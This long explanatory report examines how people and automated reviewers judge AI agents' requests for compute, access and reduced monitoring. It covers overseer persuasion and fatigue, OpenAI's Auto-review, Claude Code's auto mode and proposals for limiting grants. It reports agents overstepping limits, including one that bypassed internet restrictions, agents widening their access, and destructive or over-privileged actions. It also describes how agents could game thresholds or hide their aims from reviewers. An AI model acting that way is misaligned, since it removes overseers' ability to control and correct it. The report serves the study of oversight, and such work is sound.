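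But the agent had already helped shape those results. In an exploratory analysis, the agents' assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the programme, whereas always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues cite the 86% figure as a reason to doubt that a human approval is really a human decision. An approval is more like the final recommendation than the choices of method, so the figure probably overstates how often an overseer would follow the agent when approving a request. The agent may influence the decision earlier. If it measures progress by completed runs instead of useful findings, and assumes that no runs will fail, the engineer can assess the resulting estimate independently and still find that it supports the request.

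An overseer may not notice this influence. In their answers afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts remembered most of their choices accurately but often gave an incomplete account of why they had made them.

This makes it harder to interpret what OpenAI's researchers say about their own work. Those in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while some in pre-training said they had developed certain solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both groups may well be right, but the analysts' answers are a reason to check such accounts against other evidence, such as records of who suggested an idea first.

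The experiment is a limited guide to how overseers handle requests. Anthropic strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their effect, so the influence may be weaker in ordinary work. Both options were also defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no mistake, whereas an overseer who grants a request for less monitoring may be making one.

People also follow AI advice towards worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated their options for financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three worse ones. Advisers secretly instructed to promote a worse option raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times, and most participants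 still called those advisers helpful. The participants were making decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy, and they weren't experts reviewing proposals in their own field. Still, an overseer can't assume that an agent shares their aims because its advice seems helpful.

Poor advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say "I don't know". When an AI gave them deliberately wrong suggestions, they said so much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones barely weakened the effect. An overseer who admits to being unable to judge a request often has good reason to grant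 less or ask a colleague.

The number in a request can itself influence the overseer's decision. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the listed price influenced their valuations as much as it influenced students'. The students admitted this, while the professionals largely denied it. Similarly, an engineer who first hears "512" may see 256 as a cautious compromise, even if the work needs only 128. A simple precaution would be for overseers to write down their own figure before reading the agent's.

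In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Debaters argue for one side, as people making requests do, but a listener gives up little by changing their opinion. Fundraising is closer to a request because the listener has to give something up. An overseer, though, usually spends the company's resources rather than personal savings, and may feel the loss less. Unlike most donors approached by a canvasser, overseers can also test claims, consult colleagues, grant a small part of the request first and check how the agent's earlier promises turned out. The results show that AI can argue very effectively, but we can't infer from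 them how often a research lead with the logs open would agree.

### Skill and attention

An overseer needs to understand the research well enough to question a request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents gradually weakens this ability. The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

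The engineer in the example once planned training runs and could tell when forty were too many. After a year of approving an agent's plans, that judgment may have weakened. Newer staff may never develop it. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic employees worried about losing the deeper skills they need to write and check code. One said that when producing something is so quick and easy, it becomes harder to take the time to learn.

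Mitchell and colleagues also describe shortcuts that experienced developers take when they supervise coding agents. They treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both habits save time when the agent is reliable. But an agent that submits a plan for 512 processors may use them differently, so an overseer who approves the plan still needs to check the work. People tend to examine routine decisions quickly and find it hard to switch to slower, more careful reasoning halfway through a task. Repeated prompts for approval also tire them.

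Anthropic warned in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand", a line quoted by Pistillo and colleagues. A poor line of research is harder to spot than a program that crashes, and Pistillo and colleagues expect oversight to weaken as agents move from carrying out experiments to choosing them. They think people may then lose sight of which goals an agent is pursuing as well as how it pursues them.

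Training could make the problem worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which poor oversight shapes later models. If reviewers approve confident requests without reading them closely, and a company trains its next agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write more confident requests, which would give reviewers even less reason to read closely.

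Much of the evidence for declining skill comes from other kinds of work, and some of it is preliminary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on many earlier studies. One of those studies found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence of how an experienced researcher would judge a compute budget. A company could measure the problem directly by tracking how well the same reviewers judge requests over a year or two.

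Skill alone doesn't protect a reviewer either. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at finding difficult cancers when they used an automated detection tool. But Anthropic finds that people who know a field well succeed more often with Claude Code and recover more easily from errors, which is a reason to keep overseers involved in some of the research.

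### When agreement is right, and when companies refused

A high approval rate may simply mean that most requests deserve approval, particularly if agents have learned to ask only when they have a good reason. According to Mediafax's Romanian news report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 3 of the 50 analysts in the study who used an agent made serious errors of method, compared with 6 of the 11 who worked without one. The median time was also shorter with an agent, at 65 minutes instead of 90. The 11 had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, so the agent may not have caused the whole difference. But an overseer who rejected an agent's suggestions merely to show independence could easily do worse.

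Whether to approve a request depends on how much harm a mistaken approval would do. In the earlier invented calculation, a request for more compute raised the estimated chance that the agent had hidden aims to about 4%, and a request for less monitoring raised it to about 29%. If approval brings one unit of benefit when the agent has no hidden aims, and only harm when it does, then granting more compute is worthwhile on average as long as the harm would be less than about 24 units. For less monitoring, the limit is about 2.4 units. An overseer could therefore reasonably approve nearly every request for more compute and refuse nearly every request for less monitoring.

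Refusing requests also has downsides, including for safety. OpenAI reports that the documented working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. If agents help with that work, refusing them compute could delay a test that would have exposed a dangerous model.

Some researchers want to keep control even when agents could save them time. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* reports on interviews with 17 scientists about what they want to verify and keep under human control. A scientist who gives an agent a data analysis, for example, needs to know which methods and files it used and whether the results can be reproduced. But when a deadline is near, scientists may not check everything they said in an interview that they wanted to verify.

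Companies did accept costly delays in 2026. Irtafax reports that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning after the incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause lasted two weeks and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. In September, an agent bypassed its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would stop training, testing or running its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

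Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's criticisms by listing costly decisions the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model. thezvi accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of the decisions.

These pauses are good evidence that companies sometimes stop despite competition. They are weaker evidence about everyday requests, because OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that had already exposed a danger, and they applied to whole groups of models. An engineer reviewing a request for 512 processors usually has no such incident to justify a refusal. Refusing causes a definite delay to avoid a harm that may never happen, and if the refusal prevents the harm, there may be no evidence that it was needed.

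## How single permission requests are reviewed today

Most requests that agents make are far smaller than one for 448 processors. A coding agent may ask to fetch one file from the internet or to run one command outside its working folder, and it needs an answer before it can continue. OpenAI and Anthropic at first left most of these decisions to the user. During 2026, both companies handed many of them to a second AI model.

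### From a blocked action to a verdict

Suppose the agent in the running example needs a public dataset for one of its forty runs, and works in OpenAI's Codex. By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can read files, edit those in one folder and run local programs, but can't reach the internet. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the system that OpenAI released in April 2026 to handle requests to go outside it. The download would go as follows:

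1. The agent tries to download the dataset, and the sandbox blocks the command.
2. The agent asks to run the command outside the sandbox.
3. A separate agent, which uses the model GPT-5.4 Thinking, weighs the request against the user's intentions, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects.
4. If the reviewer approves, the command runs and the agent carries on.
5. If the reviewer refuses, it gives the agent a reason. The agent then looks for a safer route, such as a copy of the dataset already on the cluster, or asks the user. After repeated refusals the system stops the agent.

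OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because the main agent is trained to finish its task, which pushes it to treat approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the proportions with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have required 720 interruptions instead of three, so the reduction was 240-fold, close to the 200-fold reduction that OpenAI reports overall. By the end of April, Auto-review sessions accounted for most of OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop app.

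### People who approve nearly everything

A human reviewer may know things that a model doesn't, for example that another team needs the network tonight. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several ways designers have made human approval more useful than a yes-or-no button, including letting people edit an action before they approve it and asking for one decision on a whole plan.

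People who see many permission prompts approve almost all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably safe, so Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. In each session with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

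Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. It missed six that the testers refused, so using both would have blocked 943. Anthropic published these results to justify making its automated reviewer the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so an engineer protecting a real cluster might be more careful. But low stakes don't explain why the testers did worse as they answered more prompts.

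An approval may therefore be weak evidence of what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, rather than growing trust. A system that learned its rules from past approvals could treat approvals given out of fatigue as the user's preferences.

Some permission prompts also give people too little information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on a mode that approves everything. In 31, some of which overlap with those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, a command to run a script can look routine even if the script's contents are risky.

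Many users respond to constant permission prompts by removing the limits. In Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI says it built Auto-review partly because frustrated users were switching Codex to Full Access, a mode with no sandbox restrictions.

### Rules written in advance

Preset rules avoid fatigue because they apply in the same way to the thousandth request as to the first. A rule that allows downloads from one trusted site would immediately approve the agent's request for a dataset, but it would also allow every other file on that site, whether or not the project needed it.

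People often write these rules too broadly. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's users allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost any program the agent might write. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version allowed all shell commands, and another 43% had rules nearly as permissive.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared user-written rules with two other ways of supervising an agent, in an experiment on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's instructions; in one, the agent read bank transactions to help budget for a trip. One group approved or denied every action. A second decided only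 the actions that a model referred to them. The third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The group with rules blocked 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that judged every action and 54% in the group with a model. Participants in the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Having a model gave people little more protection from their own approvals, because it referred all seven overreaching actions to its group, who let 46% of them through.

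Yan's result for the comparison with the model is less certain because it didn't remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Some participants also joined the rules group after random assignment had ended, and people organising a trip may behave differently from engineers running a cluster. Still, the experiment shows that a rule reduces an overseer's work only if it settles the decision.

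### What a 99% approval rate means

OpenAI tested Auto-review on a sample of requests that users had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This suggests that Auto-review seldom rejects requests that users would approve, but it doesn't show whether its judgement is good or bad. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, and a careful reviewer could also score this high if nearly all the requests deserved approval.

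The table gives three invented ways in which a reviewer could approve 713 of 720 requests.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests denied | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests denied | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 7 | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Lax | 7 | 63 | 0 | 99% |
| Confused | 0 | 7 | 7 | 99% |

To compare these reviewers, a company needs test cases with known right answers. Real traffic at OpenAI contains few dangerous requests, so Trębacz and colleagues created synthetic ones. Auto-review caught 90.3% of the over-eager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It also caught 99.3% of attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions to run code, expose secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers often agreed that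 the missed cases weren't serious.

If Auto-review caught real over-eager actions at the same rate as synthetic ones, its seven denials in the snapshot would mean that the 720 requests included at most about eight such actions, and that it missed about one. But real cases may be harder to recognise. OpenAI also says that Auto-review does not guarantee security.

Approval rates are also hard to compare between products. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar system of the same name at the coding company Cursor. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, four times the share in OpenAI's snapshot, but the two products send different actions to their reviewers, so the higher rate doesn't show that Cursor's reviewer is stricter. Gomes and McPeak also give their reviewer the same case several times. If its answers are split, for example six to allow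 and four to block, they take this as a sign that its instructions are unclear. An overseer can run this check without knowing the right answer, but it won't catch a reviewer that is consistently wrong.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode uses rules to allow some actions and sends the rest to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and users can add narrow rules that allow others. The agent may also edit files in its project folder, because people can inspect and undo those edits later. Auto mode ignores users' broadest rules, such as one that allows any "python" command, so that the classifier reviews those commands too.

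The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. As in Codex, a refusal comes with a reason and the agent can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and a person takes over.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes those so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision with the kind of persuasion that swayed the human analysts described earlier. As a result, the classifier can't weigh a benefit such as saving three days of research unless the user has mentioned it. That matters little for one download, but an overseer deciding whether to grant 512 processors needs to consider the agent's reasons.

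Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real over-eager actions. The first stage alone needlessly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the over-eager ones. Adding the second stage cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Because the test included so few over-eager actions, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

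In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but gave too much weight to weak signs of the user's consent. For example, a request to tidy up some work doesn't authorise deleting part of its history. Human overseers face a similar problem when they have approved one large run and the agent wants to start another.

Anthropic now uses auto mode by default for its own work with Claude Code, and in August began making it the default for customers. Anthropic describes two sessions in which auto mode stopped Claude's actions. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the other, Claude was setting up read-only access to billing records but chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes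 infrastructure changes themselves.

### Permissions that users can't take back

An approval that was right when it was given can become wrong if it outlasts the need for it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 20 papers and one open-source system that let individual users control what their agents may do. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. Two of those allow changes only between sessions, so they wouldn't help an engineer who wants to withdraw access during a three-week project.

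The survey checks the 21 systems for three qualities: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. Each system has at least one, but none fully achieves all three.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, which were generally better at letting users change their minds, with some exceptions. Once a user had given Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, the app offered no way to withdraw it. New sessions started without that access, but reopened old sessions still had it. The Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself under a setting labelled "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from the user's message. Users with this setting may wrongly think they are reviewing every action. Both products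 may have changed since.

### The Oversight Game

In Codex and Claude Code, the software sends actions to reviewers. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a setting in which the agent itself decides whether to ask for review. At each step, the agent has a proposed action and chooses whether to act or ask. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust the agent or check.

| | Human trusts | Human checks |
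|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

Their main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to acting in one situation. Under two assumptions, if the switch doesn't make the agent worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either. An agent would then want more autonomy only where that didn't harm the human.

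First, the game must be a potential game, which means that a shared quantity Φ tracks how each side's own choices affect its results. The value of the game to the agent and to the human is then:

agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's behaviour

human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's behaviour

Second, the human's extra term must not fall when the agent stops asking. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption. It rules out cases where the human gains a separate benefit from being asked.

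In the proof, the human's behaviour stays fixed, so the agent's extra term doesn't change when the agent switches. If the agent gains 3 points, Φ must have risen by 3. The human also gets that rise, and the human's extra term doesn't fall, so the human gains at least 3 points.

A designer can meet both assumptions by giving the two sides the same reward. In one of the paper's simulations, an unsafe action lowers this shared reward by 50 points, asking lowers it by 0.1 and checking by another 0.1. If checking always prevents the unsafe action, and we ignore later steps, asking and checking raise the expected reward whenever the chance of an unsafe action exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

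Overman and Bayati also trained two language models to play the game, one as the agent and the other as the human, on simulated tasks with tools such as email and smart locks. The researchers decided in advance which situations were risky, and the agent learned to ask in 99.4% of those and only 3.9% of the safe ones. The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate under a shared reward, but it didn't test whether a tired engineer would do the same.

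The theorem assumes that the agent shares the human's reward, so it doesn't cover an agent with hidden aims, the case where an overseer most needs protection. A weaker result allows each side a private reward of up to κ points per step on top of a shared one. The human can then lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent stops asking, where γ is the discount factor. For a patient agent with γ at 0.99, the limit is 400κ, so small differences in aims could still allow a large loss.

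The assumption that permission requests are a burden can also be wrong. An engineer who approves each batch of runs keeps up with the project and stays in practice, and loses both benefits when the agent stops asking.

The theorem also takes the human's behaviour as given. If an engineer approves everything, asking never changes what happens. The agent can stop asking, which saves everyone time and leaves nobody worse off, consistent with the theorem, but nobody was preventing unsafe actions before either. This can persist even when both sides want safety, because the agent gains nothing by asking a human who always trusts it, and the human gains nothing by checking if the agent never asks. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe and stable arrangement exists if any safe one does, but the two sides need not settle into it.

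In the game, a human who checks can't stop an agent that has chosen to act. Overman and Bayati intend this to represent settings where intervening by force is impractical or impossible. A sandbox avoids the problem for the actions it blocks, because the agent can't take them without approval.

### The sum of many small grants

A reviewer at the sandbox boundary sees only the actions that cross it, so it did not see 9,280 of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that strategically hides its aims, since such a model might misbehave inside the sandbox or make requests that look harmless. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for this risk.

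A reviewer can also judge every request correctly by itself and still allow a total that nobody would have approved. Suppose the agent with 64 processors asks to borrow eight idle ones for a follow-up experiment. The request is reasonable, so the reviewer approves it. If the reviewer approves 56 such requests over several months and the agent never returns the processors, it ends up with 512. The agent needn't have planned this, and no reviewer ever considered whether it should have eight times its original budget.

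The number of permissions an agent holds depends on how often it receives them and how long each one lasts. An agent that receives five a week holds five at a time if each lasts a week, but 260 after a year if none expires. Time limits therefore do much to prevent accumulation. OpenAI's Model Spec requires one for every scope of autonomy.

Permissions that may be harmless separately can also be risky together. An agent that can both read a private dataset and access the internet can send private data out of the company, which it couldn't do with only one of those permissions. Twenty permissions form 190 pairs, so checking each new permission against those already granted soon becomes too much for a person to do from memory.

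*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice such combinations. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer has to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

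Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe. Some of the unsafe requests could be recognised on their own, but most depended on earlier steps. With a plain prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. When they could also see the exact action, the user's original restriction and a full log, they approved 32.5%. When the prompt arranged the same facts into a statement of what the action would do, with links to the evidence, they approved 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from the extra information. After adjustment, the benefit of the arrangement was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with each of the two fuller prompts.

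Hossain and colleagues also built an automated monitor that records where each file's contents came from. It caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without its running record of earlier events, it caught only 16. These were scripted tests with complete records, and the monitor caught fewer violations when some records were missing. But the drop suggests that a better reviewing model won't solve the problem if it is shown only the latest action.

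The reviewer's mistakes add up too. In Anthropic's test, auto mode missed 17% of over-eager actions. If an agent attempts ten such actions in separate sessions, and the misses are independent, a reviewer with that miss rate will let at least one through about 84% of the time.

People may be more willing to question a whole plan than a single step. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they dislike the design, not because they see a danger, but they are at least making a choice. To catch the borrowed processors, a reviewer would need a running total and a limit to compare it with. A program can keep the total, but someone first has to decide how much the agent should have in total.

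## How larger grants could be decided

When an agent asks for a standing grant, such as a bigger compute budget, wider access, longer unsupervised work or lighter monitoring, someone has to decide how much compute, access and autonomy it should have in total. A reviewer who sees one command at a time never has to make that decision. Researchers have proposed several safeguards for such grants but have published little evidence on how well those safeguards work for research agents.

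A hypothetical request helps to compare them. The agent with 64 processors starts a new project that would take 28 days. Once a day it stops for an hour while an engineer reads its records. The agent asks for 512 processors and an end to the daily review, and promises to finish in 3.5 days.

### Splitting the request

The agent is asking for more compute and less monitoring in one message. Twenty-eight divided by eight is 3.5, so by the agent's own figures the processors account for all the promised speed, and ending the review adds no speed. An overseer who gives a single answer to the whole message could easily miss this.

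Splitting also allows different limits for different kinds of work. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and search, nine core contributors rated how independently agents worked on 11 kinds of task. On a five-level scale, they put agents at level 4 for running experiments and for deployment, which means agents plan and carry out work within goals that people set. They put agents at level 2 for designing model architectures and learning algorithms. The contributors were rating their own project, but the spread suggests that a single level of autonomy for a whole project will be too loose for some tasks or too tight for others. A team could let an agent run experiments for days and still check every change to the learning algorithm.

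Splitting a request requires more decisions, and an overseer who approves each part separately may overlook how the parts interact. With 64 processors and a daily review, 64 processor-days of work pass between checks. Granting 512 processors raises that to 512 processor-days, and if the overseer also drops the daily review, nobody checks the work until the project ends. An agent can also use autonomy to gain access. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) calls an agent's freedom to choose how it pursues a task "delegated discretion" and argues that OpenAI's agents used it to expand their access in the Hugging Face incident. After deciding on each part, the overseer therefore needs to look at the combination once.

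### An estimate from someone else

The promise of 3.5 days assumes that output grows in proportion to compute. If output grows with the square root of compute, one of the cases of diminishing returns described earlier, eight times as many processors would make the work only about 2.8 times faster, and the work would take about 10 days.

This also changes how much compute the grant would use. The original plan uses 64 processors for 28 days, or 1,792 processor-days. The agent estimates that 512 processors would take 3.5 days, which is the same total, so the work would finish sooner without using more compute. If it takes 9.9 days, the total is about 5,070 processor-days, nearly three times as many.

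An agent is a poor choice to check its own estimate. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that agents in the Princeton-led test consulted several automated review tools about their drafts and gave too much weight to the most lenient one. They also struggled to decide which hypothesis deserved a week of compute. A researcher from a team that gains nothing from the grant would be a better choice, though they would need a few hours to learn the project and might still miss details the agent knows.

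Independent estimates are difficult for whole companies too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes two criticisms of this study: Anthropic had redacted much of the supporting data, and its spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. The second criticism also applies to the agent's request. If progress speeds up after a grant, an overseer has to work out how much of the gain came from the agent and how much from the extra processors.

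Whoever makes the estimate should also have no stake in the answer. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider with access similar to an employee's. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A colleague whose experiments depend on the agent has a similar conflict of interest.

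### Trials and track records

A limited trial could test the estimate. Suppose the project has seven equal milestones, and the agent reaches one every four days with 64 processors. The team lends it 256 processors for four days, which uses 768 extra processor-days, and keeps the daily review. The agent should reach four milestones in that time if output grows in proportion to compute, or two if it grows with the square root of compute. Reaching three would not settle which relationship holds.

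A trial reveals less about motives, because an agent with hidden aims could behave well for four days to get a larger grant. A longer record is harder to fake and covers more situations. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes easing oversight step by step as evidence of good behaviour accumulates. Under this proposal, risky actions may still need a person's approval, and the agent remains monitored and auditable throughout.

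The record an agent needs depends on how rare its failures have to be. If an agent has completed n similar tasks without a serious failure, the highest failure rate p that is consistent with the record at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, p is roughly 3/n. The failure rate could still be 14% after 20 clean tasks, 3% after 100, and 1% after 300. A record of 100 clean tasks may be enough for experiments that the team can repeat, but it is weak support for letting the agent edit the training data of the company's next model, where one failure could do lasting damage. A new version of the model also starts with no record, so a company that often replaces its models would have to keep starting the count again.

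The formula assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* proposes "verifier-matched autonomy", which means that a system's apparent autonomy is meaningful only relative to the strength, cost and speed of whatever can check its claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, distinguishes the ability to see what an agent did from the ability to tell whether it was right. It recommends granting only as much autonomy as the weaker of the two allows. Complete logs add little if the engineer can't tell a sound analysis from a flawed one, and even an expert can't judge work that the logs leave out.

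Longer unsupervised work strains both abilities. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports that, during development of the AI system of that name, people made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope and 85.5% of those about methods and parameters. Over four weeks, however, the daily median number of actions that agents took per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5. Each decision came to rest on more work than one person could inspect closely. An overseer could therefore limit the actions or processor-days between checks instead of the hours, so that a faster agent would reach its next check sooner.

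### Expiry and revocation

A temporary increase in a grant ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. The team could lend the agent 256 processors for two weeks, with enough time at the end for it to save any unfinished run. Someone has to consider each renewal, though, and can start approving them without much thought, as with other requests. To prevent this, the overseer could ask what the agent promised last time and what it delivered.

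Chan and colleagues propose two kinds of record that would help. A list of AI permissions would show which ones each agent currently has, and they consider this one of the easiest oversight measures for a company to start with. "Oversight effectiveness retrospectives" would review how well past oversight worked. They expect these to take the most effort, so a company could do them only for its largest grants.

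Revocation ends a grant early but can't recall data that has already left the company, so much depends on how quickly people act. In September 2026, when one of OpenAI's agents contacted an outside chatbot, a monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that, Pistillo and colleagues report. Between the contact and the end of the run, an agent with 64 processors could use about 180 processor-hours, and one with 512 about 1,430.

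People also need to be able to continue the work without the agent. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping enough expertise and institutional knowledge. A team could check this by suspending a grant for a day and doing some of the work itself. It would lose a day's progress, but it might find that it can no longer revoke the grant without abandoning the project.

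Somebody also needs the authority to revoke a grant. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* recommends assigning clear responsibility to people, and offers financial regulation as a model, since it requires firms to name supervisors for their automated systems. A named supervisor is less likely to assume that someone else is watching. But a supervisor who gets blamed for every mistake and no credit for faster research may refuse too many requests.

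### Decisions that companies reserve for people

Some decisions may be too consequential to delegate even to an agent with an excellent record. A reserved decision is one that a company commits to leaving with humans however capable its agents become. Pistillo and colleagues suggest reserving the authorizations described earlier, such as approval to release a model or weaken the oversight of agents, and the choice of which version of a model to develop further.

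They report that, for now, such decisions rest with senior people, including responsible scaling officers, chief scientists, chief executives and members of safety and security committees. They cite the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy and a 2024 OpenAI statement on its safety practices. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the company, according to the introduction to the lectures by Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

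These arrangements show who decides now, but Pistillo and colleagues find it unclear which decisions the companies commit to keeping with people permanently. In a November 2026 filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions", but did not name them. It is therefore uncertain whether either company has a lasting rule that would stop an agent from approving another agent's request for less monitoring.

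How much human oversight an agent needs may also depend on how independently it works. Pistillo and colleagues note that *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, treats autonomy as one of the deciding factors. If two agents have 512 processors each, the one that picks its own experiments would need more oversight than the one that runs a list written by the team. Sarma and colleagues also warn that research agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence future AI systems, so even an agent with little autonomy may need close oversight if it has wide access.

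*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The observer has the least control. An engineer who only reads an agent's records once a day is already close to being an observer, so the agent in the example is asking to remove most of the remaining human involvement.

Reserving decisions for particular people slows the work down whenever those people are busy. An agent can also get around a fixed threshold. If people must approve every run that uses more than 256 processors, the agent can start two runs of 250 without approval. A threshold for the whole project would prevent this, but someone would have to revise it as experiments typically get larger.

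### Disclosing discretionary compute

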